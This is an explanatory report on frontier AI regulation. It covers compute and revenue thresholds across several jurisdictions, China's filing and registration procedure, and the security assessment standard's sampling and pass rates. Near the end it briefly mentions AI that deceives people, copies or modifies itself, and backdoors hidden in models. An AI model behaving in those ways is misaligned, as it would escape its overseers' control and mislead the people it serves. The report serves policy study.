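California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has some reporting duties, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

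The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, and the affiliate rule stops a big company from avoiding them by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to a model's danger, because AI companies often spend heavily for years before they earn much. A start-up that raised $2 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large frontier developer until its revenue reached the threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would narrow this gap by also counting what a company spends on AI development, though its $50 million revenue requirement would still exclude a company with no revenue.

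Under California's two-part test, a very rich company has no duties under the Act if its models are small. The Act would not cover the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example even if Google had trained it.

### South Korea's three conditions

The safety duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act applies only to systems that meet three conditions in the enforcement decree. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026), published just before the law took effect, a system must reach the 10^26 compute threshold, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. China's draft export list also uses 10^26 but would apply to a model that met any one of its tests, so the South Korean rule is much narrower. A developer can calculate the compute figure itself, but the other two South Korean conditions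 depend on judgement.

It is unclear whether any model has met all three conditions. In January 2026 the government said that no model in the world had, according to *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, a report in the Seoul daily 경향신문. A ZDNet Korea report from the day the Act took effect said only that no South Korean model had. The broader claim is hard to accept if it refers to compute alone, because Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations to train. The claim is more plausible if it refers to all three conditions, but it is out of date because developers have since released several stronger models. ZDNet Korea's November 2026 review of the world's frontier AI rules explained the three conditions but did not name a model that met them.

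South Korean companies complained from the start that compute doesn't measure danger. One industry representative told ZDNet Korea that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was not necessarily a threat to society and that the government needed other criteria. The science ministry replied that the figure was one way to anticipate future risks, not an absolute standard. The two added conditions partly address the complaint, since a large but harmless model stays outside the duty. However, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would also stay outside it.

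### What counts as "high-impact" in South Korea

The Act's separate category of "high-impact AI" depends on how people use a system, not on compute. The Act lists ten areas, including hiring, loan decisions, drinking water, criminal investigation and education. Officials then consider how serious the risk is and whether a person is involved. In January 2026, a ministry official told 경향신문 that a hiring tool would not count if the personnel department made the final decision. The government expected very few systems to qualify, and the only example in the ZDNet Korea report was fully self-driving vehicles.

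Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 that companies still could not tell whether the high-impact AI category applied to them (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Loan decisions and hiring are on the list, but Kang said it was unclear whether insurance pricing, automated investing and other personnel decisions were too. Kang also doubted that having a human decision-maker settles whether the category applies. If an employee relies on an AI system's score for a job applicant, someone has to work out how much the score affected the result, and the ministry's answer in January did not explain how.

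Kang's main example concerned the word "provide", which the Act uses to define the businesses it regulates. A bank that builds its own AI system and uses it to assess borrowers provides loans to its customers, but arguably doesn't provide AI. The bank could conclude that it has no duties under the Act, not even to tell applicants that it uses AI. Applicants who don't know about the system would find it hard to challenge a refusal. Kang claimed only that the wording allows this reading, not that it is correct.

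CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, made a similar criticism before the Act took effect. It told the ministry that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and inconsistently used, and asked it to separate the duties of companies that build AI systems from those of companies that put them into services. CCIA's members would benefit from a narrower definition. In Kang's example, the problem is the opposite, because the definition may leave out a company whose system decides who gets a loan.

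The ministry's support desk for the Act had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about the transparency duty, mainly how to label AI-generated material. Lawyers worry about the high-impact category, but labelling is the more common everyday problem, probably because it affects far more companies. Kang said some firms are considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact under the Act.

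### Who counts as "the public" in China

China's rules on generative AI services have no compute or parameter threshold, so a small model can need a filing while a much larger one does not. Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to "the public" in mainland China. They don't cover companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, an assistant that a multinational's headquarters supplies only to its own staff in China is normally exempt, though privacy and data-security laws still apply. A chatbot that runs on servers abroad but serves the Chinese public is not exempt, and the internet regulator can have it blocked.

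The law firm applies the test to each function, not to the whole product. An engineering program sold in China for years can therefore come under the Measures when its maker adds a chat window or translation feature. A model that only sorts or ranks material in the background raises different questions, because it doesn't generate anything for the user.

The Measures do not define "the public", and lawyers disagree about whether it includes business customers. One view is that a service is not public if it is offered only to a closed group of named businesses that use it internally. The other is that the public includes companies as well as consumers, so the Measures would cover a standard AI service on sale to any business, as well as a tool that a customer builds into its own product for outside users. Jincheng Tongda & Neal do not take a side. They advise companies to consider whether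 the customers are specified in advance, how tightly access is controlled and where the output ends up, and they warn that selling only to businesses is not enough by itself for an exemption.

A software company that supplies a contract-drafting model to three named law firms for internal use has a good argument that the service is not public. The argument becomes much weaker if the company offers the same model to any firm that pays, and it probably fails if a customer puts the same model on a website where anyone can ask legal questions.

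Article 17 adds a further test of whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services, which list forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities. Regulators look at whether users can publish, share or discuss material and whether the service could shape opinion or organise people. An image generator with a public gallery and comments is much more likely to meet this test than an internal writing assistant, which usually does not.

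Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two tests as separate steps. A service open to the public needs a generative AI filing or the lighter registration, and one with opinion attributes also needs an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The tests overlap heavily because regulators are most likely to think a product can sway opinion if it is open to anyone. Neither test measures technical danger well. A model that could help someone build a weapon may fall outside both if its developer uses it only in-house, and a simple poetry bot with a public feed may meet both.

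### Why fixed thresholds drift, and who can change them

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, well below even the EU's threshold. Developers could therefore build the kind of model that worried legislators in 2026 without triggering the rule.

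Cheaper chips and bigger budgets cause drift in the other direction. As large training runs become ordinary, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Whether officials should lower or raise a threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If the law is aimed at the leading models of the day, the threshold should rise as those models advance. The EU's definition of systemic risk is of the second kind, because it refers to "the most advanced models", and the Commission has said that this is not a fixed level of capability. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut as the gap between its model and the best models grows.

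| Test | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | The Commission, by revising its non-binding guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations, as a presumption | The Commission, by a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block |
| California | Above 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for "large" developers | The legislature; a state department recommends updates each year from 2027 |
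| New York | Over $500 million in revenue for "large" developers | The legislature, since the figure is in the statute |
| South Korea, safety duty | At least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious harm | The cabinet, by presidential decree |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Use in a listed area, weighed with the gravity of the risk and human involvement | The National Assembly; the government can add areas by decree |
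| China, generative AI services | Offered to the public; opinion or mobilisation attributes for some duties | The agencies that issued the rules |
| China, export list (draft) | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a world top-ten place | The commerce and science ministries, by revising the catalogue |

The EU's lower threshold, which is set in guidance, rose tenfold in three months. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 suggested 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The final text raised this to 10^23. The Commission explained that the first figure was based on smaller models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. Changing the 10^25 threshold takes longer, because Parliament and the Council each have three months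 to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three.

South Korea's government has already amended its decree once, on other matters. The ministry published the changes for comment on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 21 July, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's notice *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). A new compute threshold could presumably take effect on a similar two-month schedule.

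Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, seeking changes that a decree cannot make. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys them. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Officials could then designate a dangerous model even if it was trained with too little compute to meet the present test. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would add AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel management to the high-impact category, which would settle one of the questions Kang raised in November.

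## China's filing and registration procedure

The Interim Measures for generative AI services set out the filing duty in one of their 24 articles. Article 17, in the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. It does not mention a separate filing for models, a registration for applications or a public number for either, all of which officials developed in practice.

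### From the draft to Article 17

Article 6 of the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in April 2023 required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text, issued three months later, limited the assessment to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

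In practice, this limit exempts few public services. A week after the Measures took effect, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤) advised clients in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) to read the opinion test broadly, and said that even a trial version could count as public once it had enough users. Three years later, Pi and colleagues found that the duty in practice covers all public-facing AI services, which is close to what the April draft proposed.

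The words "relevant state provisions" also left open which assessment a company had to do. Rules from 2017 on new technology in online news required a company to assess itself and then report to the Cyberspace Administration or its provincial office, which would organise its own assessment. Under rules from 2018, companies submitted their reports through a police website. The industry ministry had a separate system for new telecoms and internet services. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤) warned in 2023 that an AI company might have to deal with all three authorities, and that nobody had yet published detailed assessment rules for generative AI. The model filing procedure that emerged resembles the 2017 one, in which officials run their own examination after the company's.

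### The older algorithm filing

Algorithm filing began as a way for officials to learn about software that recommends and ranks content. A policy paper proposed it in 2021, rules made it binding in 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration published the first list in August 2022. By January 2023 the list held 223 algorithms, mostly from well-known websites and apps, with 13 from one company, according to 汉坤 (2023).

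In November 2022, new rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-edited images, video, voices and text. The rules applied to companies that offer such tools to the public and to companies that supply the technology behind them. As a result, the algorithm list now consists mainly of generative AI. Pi and colleagues found that by November 2025, 67.3% of its entries were generative AI services and another 20% were technical support for them.

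A company files an algorithm through a national website. It first submits its own details, including its business licence and proof that it employs the person responsible for the algorithm. Once officials approve these, it describes the algorithm and the products that use it. The main document is a self-assessment, and the regulator provides a separate template for each of seven types of algorithm. The templates for recommendation software focus on bias and manipulation, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The rules give officials 30 working days, but in 2023 the process usually took two to three months because companies had to correct their documents, according to 汉坤.

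This procedure did not suit chatbots well. A self-assessment submitted online can describe what a service does, but officials have to test a model to learn how it answers difficult questions. The Cyberspace Administration added a model filing, in which provincial offices meet the provider and test the product. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for combining online and offline steps. The model filing did not replace the online algorithm filing, because Article 17 requires both an assessment and an algorithm filing. Many public chatbots now go through both filings, which Chinese companies call "double filing" (*shuang bei'an*).

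| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The provider of the service, and the company that supplies its technology | A provider that runs its own, a modified or a self-hosted model | A provider whose product calls a filed model without changing it |
| What officials look at | The algorithm's purpose, workings and effects on users | The model, its training data, its test results and the live service | The product's functions and safeguards, and its link to the filed model |
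| Who handles it | The Cyberspace Administration, through a national website | The provincial office, then the national regulator | Mainly the local or provincial office |
| What the provider receives | An algorithm filing number | A model filing number | A launch number |
| Time | 30 working days in the rules; two to three months in 2023 | No fixed limit; often several months | No fixed limit; several weeks to several months |

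One chatbot can involve three filings and one registration. The company that built the model files the model and, as a technical supporter, its algorithm. The company that built the chatbot on that model registers the application and, as a service provider, files an algorithm.

### Choosing between filing and registration

The procedure for opening a chatbot to the public in China depends on who controls the underlying model, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from AppInChina, a firm that sells help with these procedures. Registration is enough if the company writes only the instructions and interface and sends each request to a model that has already been filed, but a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers needs a full filing.

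Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, also leads to a full filing. If a company fine-tunes a filed model on thousands of past itineraries, the result counts as another model because it may answer differently from the one officials examined. Of the 201 models that Beijing companies had filed by January 2026, 109 were fine-tuned from models already on the list and 92 were independently developed, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

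The company could instead leave the model unchanged and have the software look up hotel and train information before each answer. A chatbot that uses this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually qualifies for registration, but the local office can decide otherwise. Registration is generally not available if the chatbot calls a foreign model that has no Chinese filing.

A company that uses a filed model also has to check which version it is buying. Sabio (2026) warns in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that the official list may use a technical name instead of the brand name, and that one supplier can have several models under separate filings. Sabio recommends getting written confirmation from the supplier, and a promise to help with officials' questions and report changes to the model.

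### The dossier and the two reviews

Assume that the Guangzhou company has fine-tuned a model and needs a full filing. The city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, starts with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which supplies the form. The company then assesses its own model and puts together the dossier:

- the launch filing form, with details of the company, the service, the algorithm and the training data;
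- a security assessment report;
- the service agreement, the privacy policy and the rules given to the people who labelled training data;
- a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions;
- access to the model through an API, and two kinds of test account.

One kind of account has the company's additional content filters switched on, and the other has them switched off. Officials can presumably use the two kinds of account to check whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or depends on a filter to catch bad ones.

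A provider applying for registration does not need to submit the security assessment report. But according to Sabio's registration guide, a typical package includes test questions and their results, proof of the model's filing, and a description of how data moves through the product.

The provincial office checks the company's documents and tests the model. If either is inadequate, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model to address the office's comments, then resubmits. Once the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the case to the national regulator, which checks the documents again and does its own technical review. If the model fails at the national stage, the company has to file again, according to the Guangzhou guide.

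Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide lists grounds for refusal. Article 4 of the Measures describes content that services must not produce, and a model that produces it in testing is unlikely to pass. The Measures set no limit on the number of such answers, but a national standard now does. According to Sabio, a filing can also be delayed when the dossier doesn't match the product, for example when a safety control the company describes doesn't work in the test account.

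Sabio also says that model filings have no guaranteed national processing time and can take several months when officials ask for repeated tests. The 30-day limit for algorithm filings is little help to the Guangzhou company, because its chatbot cannot launch with an algorithm filing alone.

### The public number

A model that is successfully filed receives a filing number, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds to its public list. Registered applications receive a launch number (*shangxian bianhao*) instead. The CAC's latest notice, dated 20 November 2026, requires operators to display the applicable number and the model's name, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users of an application that calls someone else's model can therefore see whose model it is. The deep synthesis rules similarly require operators to display algorithm numbers and link to the published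 record.

Other companies also use the number. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores ask for an algorithm filing number before accepting a new app. Phone makers record model numbers in the regulatory papers for their devices, as Apple did for its recent iPhones.

A provider has 10 working days to report a change in the information it filed, and 20 working days to cancel the filing if it closes a recommendation service. Changes rarely appear in the public notices. The notice for September and October 2026 recorded 133 new filings and one amended filing. The notices don't show whether few providers make reportable changes or many don't report them.

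### What the totals count

The Cyberspace Administration now publishes new filings and running totals about every two months. Its first consolidated list, in April 2024, contained 117 services. By the end of that year the total was 302, of which 238 were new in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The later figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) for February, the Digital Policy Alert entry for March and April, Sabio for June, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for August, and the regulator's own notice for October. The totals for December 2025 and April 2026, and the additions for May and June, are calculated from these figures.

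| Total at | Services filed | Applications registered | New filings in the last two months | New registrations in the last two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | | |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | | |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 |
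| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 |

New registrations overtook new filings in July and August 2026, and in the following two months there were 224 registrations and 133 filings. One likely cause is that more companies now build on existing models instead of running their own. Another is stricter enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration targeted missing filings and registrations in a national campaign in 2026, and some of the newly registered applications may have already been online for a long time.

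Local governments also subsidize filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. Such subsidies give companies a reason to file products that few people will use, so an increase in filings is weak evidence that use is growing.

The totals do not count distinct foundation models either. Of Beijing's 201 filed models in January 2026, more than half were adapted from other filed models, and 80 were for a single field such as government services, education or manufacturing. Beijing Daily gave the city's share of the national total as 30%, but the regulator's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 27%, so the newspaper probably used an older national total. By 19 August 2026 Beijing had 279 filed services (央视网, *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about a quarter of the national total at the end of that month.

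The totals are also cumulative. Since June 2026, each one has equalled the previous total plus the new entries, so the regulator has not been subtracting closed services. The 1,245 filed services have all completed the procedure at some point, but the number still operating is probably lower.

The notices do not give the number of applications that officials rejected, that companies abandoned or that are still pending, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from the published data. Nobody can calculate an average waiting time either, because the list gives each filing's completion date but not its submission date.

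The older algorithm list has similar limits, but Pi and colleagues used it to study the industry. In November 2025 its entries came from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had only one. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in the June 2024 list, seven months before its chatbot became famous worldwide. A close reader of the lists could have noticed the company early, but nothing in its entry would have set it apart from thousands of others.

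### Foreign companies

The duty to file algorithms also applies to overseas entities, as 汉坤 noted in 2023, but a foreign company has practical reasons to apply through a Chinese subsidiary or partner. It needs a suitable Chinese applicant, the right internet licences and usually servers in China, according to Sabio. It also has to document training data that it may have collected years earlier, in other countries and under other rules. If another company owns the model, that company has to cooperate.

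A company that connects its product to a Chinese model, as Mercedes-Benz and Volvo did with ByteDance's, avoids putting a foreign model through the full procedure. After registering, the company is still responsible for the product, including its content filters, privacy terms, complaint channel and labels on generated material.

Apple made its own filing and used a Chinese partner's models. It had announced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in 2024, but could not offer it in mainland China and said the timing depended on regulators. On 8 July 2026 Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) completed a filing for the iPhone version, according to *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* (2026) from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. The Cyberspace Administration announced it a week later with six other services that run on the phone itself, from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Nubia and Samsung, as listed in 天极网's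 *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

The filing did not start the service. Alibaba said its Qwen model would be built into Apple Intelligence for Chinese users. On 29 September, Apple added three filing numbers to the Chinese regulatory records of the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, one of its own and two for Alibaba's models, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). Apple thus filed what runs on the phone under its own name and relied on Alibaba's filings for the rest.

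Apple's number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, starts with the place of filing and the name of the service, followed by eight digits that look like a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple applied then, the procedure took nearly 13 months. IT之家 does not explain the digits, so this is a guess, but it would fit with a process that can last far longer than the 30 working days for an algorithm.

Samsung also appears to be working with a Chinese developer. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists an announcement that several of Samsung's flagship phones would carry MiniCPM, a small model from the Chinese company ModelBest. The bulletin does not specify whether the Samsung service filed that month uses MiniCPM.

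### A register for control and a register for transparency

Many governments now keep registers of algorithms, and most researchers treat them as a way to inform the public. Pi, Li and Singh tested that view by comparing the Chinese system with Britain's register of government tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They chose two countries whose registers are mandatory and fairly mature.

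The researchers collected the official rules, explanatory notes and templates for both registers. They compared the registers' aims, legal basis and coverage, the information required, and how the authorities publish and update it. They then counted the published entries by year, type and organisation.

Chinese regulators collect much more information than they publish, and they do not release the detailed documents that companies submit. For an algorithm, the public sees the name, category, company, product, main purpose and filing number. Companies must also write a plain-language description of how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration releases the entries in batches as Word documents, so readers have to download and combine the files to search them all.

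In Britain, the public can see nearly all the information that the authorities receive. Each online record has a short summary and a longer section on how the tool works and what effect it has. Readers can search by organisation, function or region and sign up for email alerts. The register grew from fewer than ten tools in 2022 to about 80 by 2025, after it became mandatory for central government in February 2024. However, departments decide for themselves when a change is big enough to need an update.

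Pi and colleagues conclude that a register can serve purposes other than transparency, depending on its design. China's register works as approval before launch, and it also gives officials a view of the whole industry and a structure they can extend. They extended it from recommendation software to chatbots, then added labelling requirements in 2025. The scope of Britain's register has hardly changed. In 2022, a House of Lords committee argued that such a register would need regular review and some penalty for missing entries to stay reliable.

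The contrast is partly due to whom the registers cover. A government department that uses software on citizens owes them an explanation, but a company selling a chatbot has trade secrets to protect from competitors, so a British register of private AI products might publish much less. Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as aimed at private companies, but it now covers public bodies too. According to Sabio, the applications registered in May and June 2026 included an assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline and services from two provincial hospitals. People in Beijing can learn from the register that the hotline's assistant is listed, but not how it works.

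The study is based on public documents, so it describes how the registers are supposed to work. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe how Chinese officials check submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so. They also did not try to measure whether either register prevents harm. The study's conclusion that the registers serve different purposes is well supported, but it does not show which design is better.

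### The regulator's reasons and the critics' objections

The Cyberspace Administration's notices describe the filing system as a way to promote both the innovative development and the regulated use of generative AI. Article 1 of the Interim Measures adds the aims of protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations, and Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" management by category. The 2021 policy paper that proposed algorithm filing was blunter, directing officials to severely punish any violations they discovered through filing.

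Critics object mainly to the political content of the rules. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Human Rights in China, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run. Article 4 of the Measures supports this reading. It begins with the duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, before it turns to discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Providers must satisfy officials before launch, so they have to deal with forbidden topics while they are still developing the model. The same procedure also checks for privacy violations and discrimination, so it often protects and censors the same users.

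The Chinese legal scholar Liu, in the article on algorithm filing, also criticises the unclear limits on what companies must submit and the lack of a proper system for publishing it. Article 19 of the Interim Measures makes fuller publication difficult because it requires officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn during assessments. The regulator could still publish information such as the number of refusals, the usual waiting time and the most common faults without exposing any company's secrets.

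China has no single public checklist that applies in every province, according to Sabio, so a company in Guangzhou and one in Shanghai may have to submit different documents for the same kind of product. This variation lets local offices adapt quickly to new products, but it makes the cost of compliance hard to predict, especially for small companies that file only once.

Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions, and recent totals strengthen that doubt. The national regulator completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day including weekends and the October holiday, and each was supposed to include a document review and a technical review. Provincial offices do much of the testing first, which makes the pace more plausible, but the quality of the review therefore depends heavily on offices whose staffing and methods are not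 public.

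## The security assessment behind a Chinese filing

The security assessment report in a filing dossier describes how the model behaves. Providers base it on a standard that lists 31 risks and sets the size of each test and the pass marks. The best-known pass mark requires at least 90% of sampled answers to contain none of the 31 risks.

### From committee document to national standard

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the assessment method. After a preliminary draft in October 2023, it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) on 29 February 2024. Under the document's general provisions, a provider making a filing should carry out the assessment in chapter 9 and submit the report.

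A draft national standard followed on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The government issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is 44 pages long, and most of it is an appendix on how to check each requirement.

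The new version weakens the formal link to filing. It drops the instruction to follow the document when filing, and its introduction says only that the standard "supports" work such as filing and registration. In practice, providers have little choice but to follow it, because officials can withhold the filing number. A company that used another method would have to convince officials that its method was as good. Pi and colleagues list the 2025 technical standards as part of the filing system's legal basis, alongside the binding rules.

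Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test, helped to write it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response centre. The leading companies therefore probably thought they could meet the pass marks.

### Checks on the training data

Before a company collects data from a source, such as an online forum, it must sample the content, and it may not collect there if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting, it checks again and drops the source if the share is above 5%. The standard doesn't say how large these samples must be, but it does require the company to filter everything it keeps, using keywords, software classifiers, human spot checks or other methods.

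The assessment then samples the remaining training data. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean. The 2024 document applied these requirements to the training data as a whole. The 2025 standard applies them to each type of data, so a company that trains on both text and images needs at least 8,000 human checks.

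The human check is fairly precise. If only 95% of the data were clean, a sample of 4,000 would reach the 98% mark about once in 500 attempts. But a collection of 10 billion web pages could meet that mark with 200 million bad pages in it.

Assessors check at least 4,000 random items for personal information, and a single item that contains it without the person's consent or another lawful basis makes the result "non-compliant." A company must also respect websites that bar automated collection, and keep contracts for data it buys. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text, CSET says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry. The doubt is reasonable, since it is hard to see how a company that trains on billions of web pages could have obtained consent from everyone they mention.

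### Keywords and question banks

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the standard sets different minimum numbers for each.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords for each risk | Test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age | 9 | 100 | 50 |
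| Commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright or trade secrets | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider updates it at least weekly. Providers can use the list to filter training data, screen what users type and check the model's answers. A keyword check is quick, but it can flag a history lesson about a banned movement and miss an insult phrased in ordinary words.

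The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. The minimums for individual risks total 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. The 2025 standard also requires the bank to cover every language and type of output the service offers, which the 2024 document did not require.

Each provider writes its own question bank, so two companies that both report a score of 93% may have asked questions of very different difficulty. A company that wants a good score also has a reason to avoid the hardest questions. Officials can correct for this by testing the model with their own questions during filing, but those questions and the results are not public.

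### Sampled answers and refusals

For the main test, the provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks. People judge one sample and software judges another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't meet it by adding a filter that blocks bad answers before users see them. Users of the finished service should see bad answers less often than in the test, because the filters are on.

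A model that refused every question would do very well on this test, since a refusal rarely contains a risk. The standard therefore adds two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The provider samples at least 300 of these questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sample.

The other bank holds questions that the model should answer. Its required topics include China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. The provider again samples at least 300 questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government would presumably belong in the first bank, and a question about how the National People's Congress works in the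 second. A general chatbot therefore can't pass by declining every question about Chinese politics. A specialised model can skip some topics. A medical chatbot's provider may leave history out of the second bank, for example, but must then add it to the questions the model should refuse.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The pass marks are the same in both versions, but the later one changes who counts the results and what else the provider must do, and it drops some clauses.

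| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% mark | In the chapter on assessment | In the main requirements on model output |
| List of 31 risks | A binding part of the document | An appendix "for reference" |
| Checks on sampled answers | Three, by people, keywords and classifiers | Two, by people and by software |
| Model underneath the service | A third party's model must already have a filing | No such clause |
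| Users who enter illegal content | Suspend them after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets the limit and announces it |
| Chips and software | Assess whether supplies are secure | No such clause |
| Hidden "backdoors" in the model | Not mentioned | Regular inspections |
| Models on phones and other devices | Not mentioned | Keyword checks on the device, with regular updates |
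| Signatures on the report | At least three responsible people | No such clause |

The 2025 version also puts the sample sizes and refusal thresholds in a reference appendix, while the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% threshold are in the main text. A provider could in theory defend a different sample size, but few are likely to try while officials use the appendix as their guide.

The table leaves out one clause that was deleted and not replaced. The clause, in the 2024 document, asked providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that people could use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It came with no test, question bank or pass mark, so removing it changed little in the assessment.

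### How much a sample of 1,000 can show

Suppose that 88% of a model's answers would be clean if it answered an unlimited supply of questions like those in the bank. In a sample of 1,000, the average number of clean answers is 880. The number varies by chance from one sample to the next, and its standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3

The model needs 900 clean answers, almost two standard deviations above its average. That happens about 3% of the time. The same calculation for other models gives the following chances:

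| True share of clean answers | Chance of passing one check of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | About 3% |
| 89% | About 17% |
| 90% | About 53% |
| 91% | About 88% |
| 92% | About 99% |

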